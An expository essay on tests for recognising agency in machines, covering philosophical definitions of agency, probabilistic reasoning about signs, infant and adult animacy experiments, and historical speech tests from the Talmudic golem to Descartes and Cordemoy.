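# Tests for recognising agency in machines, and whether fluent conversation undermines them

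## What is agency, and what must a test for it do?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has it. People have long used rough tests to tell agents from other things, such as whether the thing moves by itself, whether it answers, or whether it would be acceptable company at dinner, a test that appears in a remark by the cognitive scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Hard cases were rare for most of history, but machines that converse have made them common.

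Suppose you ring your bank about a missing payment. A voice greets you, asks for the date, points out that you gave last year's, and apologises for the delay. You want to know whether you are talking to somebody or something. This matters in practice because somebody could bend a rule for you or lie to you, and you could blame them if the payment never turned up. Your only evidence is the voice and what you already believed about bank helplines. How useful that evidence is depends first on what you mean by the question.

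### The kitchen robot

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) writes that, by all accounts, an agent is a system that acts to bring about certain goals, whether fixed or flexible. A small kitchen robot, for example, might have the goal of keeping the floor clear of cans. When a can falls, the robot detects it with a camera, rolls over, picks it up and puts it on the counter. If a chair is in the way, the robot goes round it, and if the can rolls under the table, the robot follows. To do this, the robot needs a goal, some representation of where the can is, and movements that change when the representation changes, but it doesn't need to care about cans. On this minimal definition, an agent is a system that has goals and some representation of its surroundings, and acts on that representation to reach its goals.

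Whether something adjusts to changes matters more than the result it produces. The post *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An observer who saw only the one pipe could not tell the rock from a device that regulates the flow. To find out, the observer would have to change the pipe or work out what would happen if it changed.

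Even this modest definition has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal. They tie this to metabolism, since the agent keeps itself going by adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium qualifies even though it has no mental representations, but the kitchen robot does not. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that artificial systems were still far from qualifying. Watching the robot for longer would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree on everything it does.

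### Three stronger senses

People who ask whether a voice belongs to somebody usually mean more than the kind of agency a can-collecting robot has. They may mean that the speaker acts for reasons it could state. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), traces this idea to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom a person acts intentionally if and only if she is in a position to say, from her own point of view, why she did what she did. She need not have prepared the answer in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a householder who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. She can say why she turned on the light. She alerted the burglar unintentionally, but that still counts as her action because it resulted from something she meant to do.

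Many philosophers add that the reason must have caused the action, and in the right way. The standard example of a reason causing an outcome in the wrong way is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought of letting go that his grip loosens. His wish caused the outcome he wanted, but loosening his grip was not something he did. The kitchen robot and a cat stalking a bird both meet the minimal definition but fail this one, because neither can answer "why?"

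Or they may mean that an agent starts a chain of causes and does not merely pass one on. Adrian Wyard uses this idea when he traces the effects of a pebble used as a tool back to the person using it. Some philosophers think this power goes beyond having reasons. Somebody sitting idle on a bench may stretch out a leg for no reason and with no prior intention, and on their view she has started something, so she passes this test even though she fails Anscombe's. Their opponents reply that to start an action is just to have one's own intentions or desires cause it, whatever caused those in turn. On the opponents' view, the robot is at least a candidate for agency if its stored goal can count as an intention. On the stricter view, it is hard to say what observation would show this power even in a human being.

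A third meaning is that the thing is answerable for what it does. In *Chapter One* of a book on agency, David Weissman writes that fire and wind control a good deal, but their actions lack intention and inhibition and earn no credit or blame. A four-year-old who takes a biscuit unprompted can tell you why she did it, but no court would hold her responsible. A person can also be answerable for a duty whether or not he intended to take it on. Vorhölter (2024), in *Agency*, an encyclopaedia entry on the concept in anthropology, describes Samoan political assemblies whose members look to what the holder of a role ought to do, or has promised, and avoid guessing at motives. A person of a certain standing owes food or gifts whatever his circumstances or wishes.

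The voice on the helpline may therefore do well on one criterion for agency and badly on another. It can give a reason for wanting the date, but it is unclear whether anyone can hold it to a promise, which is probably a legal question for the bank.

### Intelligence, consciousness, moral status

Agency is also easy to confuse with related concepts such as intelligence. Wong notes that AI researchers are careful about crediting machines with intelligence or understanding but readily credit them with agency. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, without defending the premise. The kitchen robot example suggests that a little agency requires very little intelligence. It is less clear whether intelligence requires agency. Wong doubts that reasoning and abstraction are possible without agency, because working through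 a problem is itself something a thinker does.

Agency is also distinct from consciousness, in the sense of having experiences. Pettit counts the bodies that govern societies and represent them abroad as group agents, but few people suppose that a ministry feels anything. Moral status, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake, is also distinct from agency. Philosophers are unsure when an infant becomes an agent, but people care whether the infant is in pain regardless of the answer.

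### Being an agent and passing for one

To attribute agency to a thing is to take it for an agent, whether or not it is one. People do this freely. Wong cites the psychologists Heider and Simmel, who showed in 1944 that people will credit even moving geometric figures with agency. Attribution also differs from place to place. Vorhölter points out that where people believe gods, spirits or dead ancestors are powerful agents, the belief shapes much of their social life. She also describes actor-network theory, a school of social thought which holds that things can have agency without intention, because agency always belongs to a network of relations. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, also disputes the assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual system. On views like these, asking only about the helpline voice leaves out the bank and the people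 who set the voice up, though they are part of the answer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes less sharply than most between attributing agency to a system and the system having it. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Wong gives the example of a woman who likes Handel. When the opera puts on *Orlando*, you can predict that she will buy a ticket without knowing anything about her brain. For Dennett, if we have to treat a thing this way to make sense of its behaviour, then it is an intentional system, and no further fact about its insides is needed. A scientist who could calculate the motion of every particle in the woman's body would still miss the pattern in her behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory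 of action are realists, who think the attribution is correct only if the system has the right internal states with the right content.

Dennett's view still leaves room for mistakes. A thermostat's behaviour makes sense once you know what its designer built it to do, so beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation. Someone who says it dislikes the cold has attributed too much to it, even by Dennett's own standard.

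### Two ways to investigate

Wong begins by separating two problems that philosophers usually treat as one. The first is whether a system did something or whether it merely happened to the system, as when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes a person's hand rise. The second is whether the system can act at all. Nobody doubts that healthy adult humans can act, so philosophers have gone straight to classifying their movements. With a machine, one must first ask whether it is an agent. This may be the easier judgment, because an observer can be unsure whether any single movement was an action and still be fairly confident that the thing making it is an agent.

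Wong then sets out two approaches. One starts from **architecture**. A researcher picks systems that everyone accepts as agents, studies how they work inside, and asks which parts of that organisation agency requires. If it requires the faculty of reason, only human beings qualify. If it requires central control over the behaviour of the whole organism, some single-celled creatures qualify too, as the philosopher Tyler Burge has argued. If it requires self-maintenance, agents must be alive or something like it. The weakness of this approach is chauvinism. It starts from familiar agents and tends to recognise only those, though Wong sees no argument yet that other designs could not support agency.

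A researcher who starts from **behaviour** is more like a field biologist meeting a new species. She cannot open it up, so she watches it, interacts with it, and asks whether it behaves as though it were acting, or whether she can make sense of it only by taking the intentional stance. Wong classes the Turing test as behavioural, since a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. The behavioural approach makes it too easy to see agents everywhere, and stricter conditions for attributing agency only partly solve this. Wong argues that if we discovered that a system had nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency, we would surely withdraw the attribution, however much the system had behaved like an agent. He concludes that an investigation must draw on both approaches.

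Wong's argument depends on distinguishing a sign, which makes a conclusion more or less likely, from a criterion, which settles it by definition. Fever is a sign of influenza, but the criterion is infection with the influenza virus. If we would stop calling a machine an agent after learning what was inside it, then its behaviour was only a sign of agency. Dennett's followers can reject this argument because they take the pattern in a machine's behaviour to be what makes it an agent.

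The same feature can also be a criterion for one kind of agency and a sign of another. Being in a position to say why one acted is Anscombe's criterion for intentional action. It is at most a sign of minimal agency, and a poor one to insist on, because cats and infants have minimal agency without it. A system can also produce an answer to "why?" without being in a position to give one, as when a recorded message gives a reason for the delay on the line.

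Sims (2019), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, argues that the adult concept of an agent gets its reference from a basic disposition to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing. If so, philosophers cannot work out the criterion for agency by reflection alone, and somebody has to investigate what the disposition picks out before agency can be defined.

### What a sign is worth

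For signs there is an exact rule, which follows from the ordinary laws of probability. Write the odds that a thing is an agent as the probability that it is one divided by the probability that it is not. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a thing is an agent before you observe the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the thing is an agent, divided by its probability if the thing is not. The probability that the thing is an agent and shows the sign equals the probability that it is an agent times the probability that an agent shows the sign. The same goes for non-agents. Dividing the first product by the second shows that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

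Every agent with a body has weight, but weight isn't evidence of agency because every stone has it too. In the formula, the top and bottom of the ratio are both 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. People easily miss this when a sign is more impressive, because they notice that all the agents they know have it and don't ask how often non-agents have it too. A sign that only a few agents show can be far better evidence, provided that non-agents hardly ever show it.

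The absence of a sign can also be evidence against agency. If every agent of some kind shows a certain sign, anything that lacks it is not an agent of that kind. But not all minimal agents can converse fluently, so a dog's inability to do so is little evidence that it isn't one.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the possible non-agents can do. When the only alternatives to a person were things like furniture and weather, an answer in whole sentences was almost conclusive evidence of a person. The same answer is weaker evidence on a helpline, where it could come from a machine built to give it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is correct only if the signs are independent once you know whether the thing is an agent. The greeting, correction and apology from the bank's voice may not be independent, because one piece of training could account for all three.

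A useful test must therefore produce an observable result that is more likely from agents of the relevant kind than from the non-agents that might be mistaken for them.

### Language models, with and without tools

The machines whose agency is in doubt are now mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used example conversations and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated highly. Critics have called such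 models "stochastic parrots". Wong thinks the reinforcement learning appears to give the system goals of its own in some sense, because it makes the system's outputs sensitive to what earns reward, but he does not think this is enough to settle whether the system is an agent.

A plain chatbot is a model of this kind whose text is a conversation. You write, the model continues with a reply, and it does nothing more until you write again. It affects the world only through the person reading its replies.

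Developers can also connect the same model to tools. A surrounding program checks the model's output for commands, such as a web search, a piece of code to run or an email to send. It carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This cycle can repeat for many steps without anyone typing. If a search fails, the program adds the failure to the text, and the model may respond with a different command, much as the kitchen robot changes course for a chair. A plain chatbot can only write that it has moved your appointment, but a model with access to your calendar can actually move it, and you can check the calendar to see whether it did.

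## How do people recognise agents that do not speak?

Most agents never speak, so people usually have to recognise them by what they do. In *Robotic Agency*, Wyard describes the old everyday rule that if something moved towards us, or did much at all, we could safely assume it was an agent. The rule needs refining, because a landslide can move towards us without being an agent. Psychologists have studied cues such as whether a thing starts moving by itself, keeps pursuing a goal when something blocks the way, and responds contingently, meaning that its reactions depend on, and closely follow, what another party has just done.

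Almost from birth, babies seem to notice the difference between things that set off without a visible push, such as a beetle, and things that stay still until something hits them, such as a billiard ball. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), babies only a few days old turn preferentially towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves and change speed.

In a short essay in *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019), Jon Bowen describes how agents deal with obstacles. A dropped object stops when it reaches the ground, but a person who wants to go further down can fetch a shovel, and then a jackhammer if the shovel fails. Bowen thinks we perceive this pattern directly, without first forming a theory about the person's beliefs and desires. Other animals may be sensitive to it too. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour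 in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) reports that dogs expect a thing to pursue goals once they perceive it as animate.

### Shapes in a film

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard cut-outs slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

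Only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living beings, mostly people, though two women saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and the couple escape while the first man breaks up his own house in a rage.

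A second group of 36 women was told to treat the shapes as people, so the interesting result is how closely they agreed about what those people were like. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or domineering, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel linked these judgments to particular movements. For example, the small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they enter and leave together.

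Another 44 women watched the film backwards. All but two still saw the shapes' movements as human actions, but their stories varied much more. One saw a man struggling with fate, and another saw a prisoner whose executioner had come to kill him.

These women knew they were watching a film, so words like "angry" may only have been a convenient way to describe it. Heider and Simmel themselves used "fight" and "chase" in their list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. They had also arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase, so we cannot learn from their results how readily people see agents in shapes that drift aimlessly.

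### What infants expect of a jumping ball

Infants cannot have picked up a habit of talking about shapes in a film as if they were people. Psychologists usually test infants by showing them the same event until they lose interest, then timing how long they look at a changed event. Infants generally look longer at something new or unexpected.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with animated balls. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews the research, describes the procedure. One group of infants saw a small ball move towards a larger one, stop at a barrier, go back, then jump over the barrier and touch the larger ball. A control group saw the same jump, but the barrier stood behind the small ball, so the jump served no purpose. Both groups then saw trials without the barrier, in which the small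 ball either jumped as before or went straight to the larger ball.

Infants who had seen the ball jump over an obstacle looked longer when it made the same jump after the obstacle was removed than when it took a straight path. The control group looked about equally at both. The first group apparently expected the ball to take the shorter route now that it could. Novelty alone doesn't explain their response, because the straight path was the new one.

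Gergely and his colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds take the intentional stance towards the ball. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, replied that the result shows only that infants attribute a goal. A thing that turns left when its target turns left must be able to adjust its movements, but it need not have a belief about where the target is. The Premacks also objected to treating rationality as a precondition for intentions, since this would rule out irrational agents. They wondered whether an infant would still attribute a goal to a creature that walked backwards, or cleaned its glasses on the way.

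Csibra and Gergely later moved towards the more modest interpretation. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they illustrate it with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind. They argue that infants start with the first kind of explanation and later build the second on it. If so, infants can recognise goal-directed movement without supposing that the moving thing represents its surroundings. Even the minimal definition of agency requires that kind of representation.

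Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested whether infants expect agents to act efficiently or have just learned something simpler, such as that agents travel in straight lines or that one particular ball jumps only as high as necessary. Twenty six-month-olds watched a ball with a face leap over tall barriers. Then a much lower barrier fell in its way, and the ball either made a new, low jump or repeated its highest one. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4 seconds. A rule about straight lines cannot explain this difference, because both paths were curved. In a further experiment, infants expected an efficient jump even from a ball that had earlier jumped high for no reason, so they had not simply learned that this ball was efficient.

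Infants can attribute a goal to an object without seeing it start moving by itself. Wik describes a follow-up in which the ball flew in, so infants of 9 and 12 months could not tell whether it had launched itself or been thrown. They still expected it to take the direct path once the obstacle was gone. Younger infants seem to need more cues. At six and a half months, infants attributed goals to a person and a humanoid robot that went round an obstacle, but not to a box that did the same. In a later experiment, infants of that age attributed a goal to the box when it sometimes went round to the left and sometimes to the right.

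Wik combined 15 papers covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and there was essentially no difference in the control conditions. He found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments may have been more likely to be published, so the true effect could be smaller. One experiment in the more recent *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) also found that 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer when a character took a needless detour. The data were about 324 times more probable if infants expected efficiency than if they did not (the Bayes factor).

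Looking time is still an indirect measure. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) concluded that infants respond separately to what looks new and to what is unexpected, so longer looking could reflect either. This is less of a concern for the jumping ball than for many other experiments, because the infants looked longer at the action that looked more familiar. Experiments that track where infants look before an action finishes have been less encouraging. In some, 12-month-olds expected a figure to repeat its old path even when its goal had moved elsewhere.

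### Objects that respond

In *Whose gaze will infants follow*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether infants would treat a strange object as something that could look. The object was about the size of a dog and covered in brown fur. It had no recognisable body parts, except for the eyes, nose and ears it had in some conditions. In some conditions it responded to the infant, beeping when the infant made a sound and flashing a light when the infant moved.

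The researchers tested 83 12-month-olds, each in one of five conditions. Four used the object, with or without a face, and it either responded to the infant or did not. The fifth used an adult stranger who responded. Each infant in an unresponsive condition got as much beeping and flashing as a paired infant in a responsive condition, but at times unrelated to its own behaviour. After a minute, the person or object turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. The researchers counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted looks in the other direction, so a score of zero meant no preference.

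| What the infant faced | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Responsive person | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

Every score except the last was reliably different from zero. Infants followed the object's "gaze" if it had a face or responded contingently, and having both made little difference. The object moved and made noises by itself in every condition, so self-started movement alone was not enough. The groups were small, with 13 to 20 infants each in the final analysis. Johnson and colleagues also admitted that infants might put responsive things in a separate category without attributing intentions to them.

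Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether watching an object respond to another person is enough for infants to treat it as an agent. They placed a faceless furry object on a stage, where it beeped and flashed for a minute while an experimenter knelt nearby. The object then turned to one side, and they measured how much longer infants looked in that direction than in the other.

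In the first experiment, 75 infants aged 12 to 13 months saw one of three scenes. When the experimenter talked to the object, smiled at it and paused for its beeps, infants followed the direction in which it turned, with an average score of 2.56. When he clapped his hands at it playfully, the average score was 2.05, though this result disappeared under two other scoring methods. When he stared silently at the floor, the average score was −0.20, no different from chance.

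In the second experiment, with another 75 infants, the experimenter knocked two sticks together and the object responded with the same timing as in the conversation. This time he kept a neutral expression and looked at his hands. After this, the infants did not follow the object's turn, although another group again did so after a conversation. The infants might have ignored the object because the experimenter did, so Beier and Carey repeated the stick scene with 25 more infants while he watched the object closely. These infants did not follow its turn either.

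Beier and Carey then showed similar scenes to 89 adults, using a green object with no fur, and asked why it had turned. Of 19 adults who had seen the conversation, 11 used psychological language, saying for instance that it was looking at something or wanted to talk. Only 2 of 17 did so after the stick-clapping, and 6 of 20 did when the experimenter spoke and the object stayed silent. Observers therefore tended to see an agent when friendly treatment by a person and responses on cue together looked like a social exchange, but not when either occurred alone.

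This finding applies when infants watch an exchange from outside. Beier and Carey think infants may use a different mechanism when an object responds to them directly, as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, and that contingency alone may then be enough for infants to treat it as an agent.

### What children call alive

In interviews, the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether things such as the sun, the wind or a bicycle were alive. He reported that young children first counted anything active or useful as alive, and later anything that moved. Somewhat older children counted only things that moved by themselves, such as the sun and the wind but not a bicycle. Eventually they counted only animals and plants. These answers depend partly on how children understand the word "alive", so they are not a direct measure of whether children see agency. But they show that children can give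 self-started movement, the cue that attracts newborns, as a reason for their judgements.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology, found that this way of deciding did not work well for computers. An electronic toy that plays noughts and crosses sits still, so asking whether it moves by itself does not help a child decide. The children Turkle observed argued about the toy's psychology, including whether it knew what it was doing and whether it could cheat. To cheat, the toy would have to break the rules on purpose, so these children were asking about something closer to intentional action than to movement.

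Turkle later heard children say that a robot could be "alive enough" for a purpose. At a museum exhibition with live giant tortoises that barely moved, some children thought robots would have done just as well. They knew the tortoises were alive and robots would not be, but they did not think this mattered for an animal that was only there to be looked at.

### Why people might see too many agents

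The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie offered an evolutionary explanation for why people see agents where there are none. Mistaking a boulder for a bear wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people have a "hyperactive" agency-detection device, and used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

The argument can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that a rustle in the bushes comes from a predator. Let *m* be the cost of staying when there is a predator, and *f* the cost of fleeing when there is none. The expected cost of staying is *pm*, and the expected cost of a needless flight is (1 − *p*)*f*. Fleeing is better when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to:

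*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If staying when a predator is present does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly, it is better to flee whenever the probability that a predator is present is above 1 in 1,001. An animal that fled at exactly that probability would be following the best policy even though 1,000 out of every 1,001 flights would be needless.

This shows why it can be useful to act as if an agent were present, but not why one should believe that it is. You can step back from a rustle while thinking it is probably the wind. Belief in spirits needs a further explanation, since people who mistake a boulder for a bear normally stop believing in the bear once they see the boulder. The harm done by false alarms also varies, and an animal that bolts at every gust may not get enough to eat.

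The experiments give mixed evidence on how oversensitive people are to signs of agency. Adults readily described cardboard triangles as angry, but Johnson's infants did not follow the turn of a furry, noisy object that moved by itself, and most of Beier and Carey's adults described the green object in mechanical terms unless it had taken part in a conversation. The infants who watched animations may not have been mistaken, either. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* (2022) leaves open whether infants think the shapes are real agents or understand them as representing fictional events. The adults certainly knew that the green object was a device.

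False alarms could also occur without any built-in bias. In a world without films or machines, nearly everything that went round obstacles to reach a target was an animal, so this movement was very strong evidence of an agent. People could have learned or evolved to trust it for that reason, and would then be fooled by a cartoon that reproduced it. The predator explanation adds that people should accept weaker evidence when failing to notice an agent would be dangerous. A fight between cardboard shapes is a poor test of this because the viewers are not in danger.

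### What these cues detect

Goal pursuit and contingent response show that something is adjusting what happens to suit the circumstances, but not where that something is. Johnson's furry object responded to infants because experimenters behind a curtain controlled its light and beeper and turned it with a hidden handle. The agency the infants responded to was real, but it was the experimenters'. The triangles in Heider and Simmel's film didn't adjust to anything, because every movement was fixed before anyone watched it. The purposes in the film came from the people who had arranged the shapes.

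A very simple machine can produce the same cues without an operator. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a toy vehicle with a light sensor on each side at the front, each wired to the motor of the opposite rear wheel. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. If the lamp moves, the vehicle changes course, as Premack and Premack expected a thing with a goal to do when its target moved. It is debatable whether the strength of the light on its sensors represents where the lamp is, and so whether the vehicle is even a minimal agent.

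A contingent response can be just as easy to build, since a microphone wired to a buzzer can beep whenever a baby makes a sound. Such devices could show the same cues as animals long before anyone could build a machine that held a conversation, because following a lamp or answering a noise takes one simple connection between a sensor and a motor or buzzer. No circuit that simple could give a sensible answer to whatever a person said.

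## Why was speech taken as the sign of a mind?

People told stories about testing an artificial person by talking to it long before anyone could build a talking machine. One of the earliest is in the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and legend. In the version published by the Posen Library as *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, so he concludes that one of his colleagues made the man and tells him to return to his dust.

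Rava's man presumably walked to Zeira, so he would have counted as an agent under the everyday rule about movement. His silence alone is weak evidence against that, since a deaf, frightened or foreign man might not have answered either. But Zeira may have tried more than once, since in the translation in Sefaria's *Robot*, a page of source texts, he "would speak" to the man, who "would not reply". Zeira also had more reason than most people to suspect that a silent stranger was artificial, because some of his colleagues could create animals. In the next lines of the Talmud, two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and use it to make a calf.

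The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* points out that the story gives no reason why Rava sent the man or why Zeira unmade him. Later readers have supplied reasons. Sapir (2023) calls the passage a Talmudic Turing test and connects it with the view, usually credited to Aristotle, that speech is what defines a person. Such artificial men later became known as golems. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, several sources explain that a golem cannot speak because it has no intellectual soul, but others disagree. In one legend, a golem speaks, warning against idol worship and demanding its own death. Two rabbis later decided that a golem could not count towards the quorum for communal prayer.

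In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, Professor Spalanzani passes off a clockwork doll called Olympia as his daughter. A student named Nathaniel falls in love with her and reads her his poems for hours. She says only "Ah, ah!" and, when he leaves, "Good night, dearest." He decides that she alone understands him. Her voice seems to him to come from within himself, and Hoffmann remarks that it must have, because she never said more than those few words.

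Nathaniel's friend Sigismund finds Olympia uncanny because she walks too regularly and sings in time like a musical box. But she is a success at tea parties, and only a few students realise she is a machine before Spalanzani and his partner fight over the doll. After that, people grow suspicious of each other. Lovers ask their mistresses to sing and dance a little out of time, to knit or play with the dog during readings, and above all to talk in a way that presupposes thought and feeling. Some couples grow closer and others part. One guest has claimed that Olympia's sneezes were the sound of her clockwork winding itself up, so people at tea parties now yawn constantly and never sneeze.

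The sneezing is a joke, but it shows how easily a sign loses its value once people know others are looking for it, since anyone can stop sneezing. Talk that shows thought is much harder to fake, and the lovers assume that no clockwork could produce it. René Descartes had argued for that assumption long before Hoffmann wrote.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes believed that animal and human bodies are machines, and he knew that machines could be lifelike. In his *Treatise on Man* he describes fountains in royal gardens where visitors stepped on hidden tiles. One tile made a statue of Diana hide in the reeds, and if the visitor went after her, another made Neptune come forward with his trident. Each tile set off one performance, which illustrates well what Descartes meant by the "organs" of a machine.

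In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagines a machine that looks like a human being and imitates our actions as closely as is practically possible. He gives two tests for telling it from a real person.

Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, even in response to what someone does to it. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place, and cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he thought a machine could never arrange words in different ways to reply appropriately to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can.

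The test of action measures breadth of ability. Descartes expected that such a machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, but would inevitably fail at others. Those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. An examiner should therefore keep changing the task. Making one task harder would be less useful, because a machine built for that task might still succeed.

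Descartes explains the reason under the test of action, but the test of speech needs it too. For speech, the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine does what it does because of the arrangement of its organs.
2. Each arrangement serves only some particular action, such as one reply to one remark.
3. To reply aptly on any subject, a speaker must be ready for an unlimited variety of remarks.
4. A machine would therefore need a vast number of organs, and in practice no machine could hold enough of them.
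5. So no machine replies aptly on any subject.
6. Human beings do, so something other than an arrangement of organs must guide what they say. Descartes calls it reason, and describes it as a universal instrument, meaning one that serves on every occasion.

For the test of action, replace "reply aptly on any subject" with "act competently in all the circumstances of life".

A rough calculation supports the fourth step, given the second. Suppose a machine has a vocabulary of only 1,000 words and nobody says more than ten to it at a time. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, strings of exactly ten words. If only one in a million million makes sense, that still leaves 10¹⁸ remarks to provide for. A craftsman who fitted one organ a second would need more than 30 billion years. Even then, the machine's replies would not depend on anything said before the latest remark.

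Descartes called it "morally" impossible for a mindless machine to speak aptly, which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes. He did not think a talking machine would be a contradiction. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he put the probability of apt speech without a mind at practically zero, which makes apt speech overwhelming evidence of a mind.

He was less careful when he applied the test of action to animals. He argued that if animals' skills came from reason, they would have more of it than we do and would surpass us at everything. This doesn't follow, because a person can use reason to become a chess champion and still be unable to sing in tune. It is still true that great skill at one task is only weak evidence of a general capacity, and that ordinary competence at many unrelated tasks is much stronger evidence.

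### What counts as speech

Parrots can say words, so Descartes had to explain why their speech doesn't show that they have minds. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reproduced on an Appalachian State University page about his views on language, he wrote that the only outward actions that can show a body contains a thinking soul are words or other signs that are relevant to particular topics and do not express a passion.

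His definition includes "other signs" because deaf people who do not speak invent signs of their own. He requires relevance to rule out parrots, but he doesn't require good sense. Mad people's talk still counts because it is about something, even when it does not follow reason.

The condition about passions rules out cries of joy or sadness, and also anything that a trainer can teach an animal. If you give a magpie a treat whenever it says good-day to its mistress, then on Descartes's account the word expresses only the bird's hope of eating. Developers also use reward to train language models to answer people, but a model's answers change with the topic, as Descartes's relevance condition requires, whereas the magpie says one phrase on one kind of occasion. Any remaining objection must be that reward shaped the model's answers at all, and people also learn to talk partly from the approval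 of others.

Descartes also wrote to the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649 that speech is "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body" (*Correspondence*). In the same letter he admits that he cannot prove that animals have no thoughts, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He thinks it only more probable that worms and flies move like machines than that they all have immortal souls. On his view, then, a creature that does not speak might still think.

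More replied that this reasoning would deny thought to infants as well. Descartes answered in April that he credited infants with minds only because he saw that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show any certain sign of thought. This adds a second kind of evidence, since even an infant that can't yet talk belongs to a kind whose adults do. A talking machine has no such relatives, so we can judge whether it thinks only by what it says itself.

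Descartes thought that neither animals nor machines could use language as people do. The linguist Mark Dingemanse notes that many people now deny that animals have any language but accept that computers may well master it.

### Using speech to find other people

Descartes was mainly interested in what separates human beings from animals and machines. Géraud de Cordemoy, a Parisian lawyer and follower of Descartes, applied the argument to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* explains that his *Discours physique de la parole* (physical discourse on speech), published in 1668, opens with the question of how he can be certain that other human beings think. He knows directly that he thinks, but the others might be mindless automata that only behave as if they had clever thoughts.

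According to *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies*, this doubt arises only for someone who believes both that a human body could be alive and fully working without any connection to a mind, and that each of us knows our own mind directly, without inference. Someone who thought that a living human body must have a mind would have no reason for the doubt.

Cordemoy uses speech to settle whether other people have minds. Much of what their bodies do could be mechanical, including cries and gestures of pain. In *Discours Physique de la Parole*, he separates natural signs like these, some of which animals share with us, from instituted signs such as words, which have their meaning by convention. He thinks no mechanism could explain the complex and inventive ways people use instituted signs.

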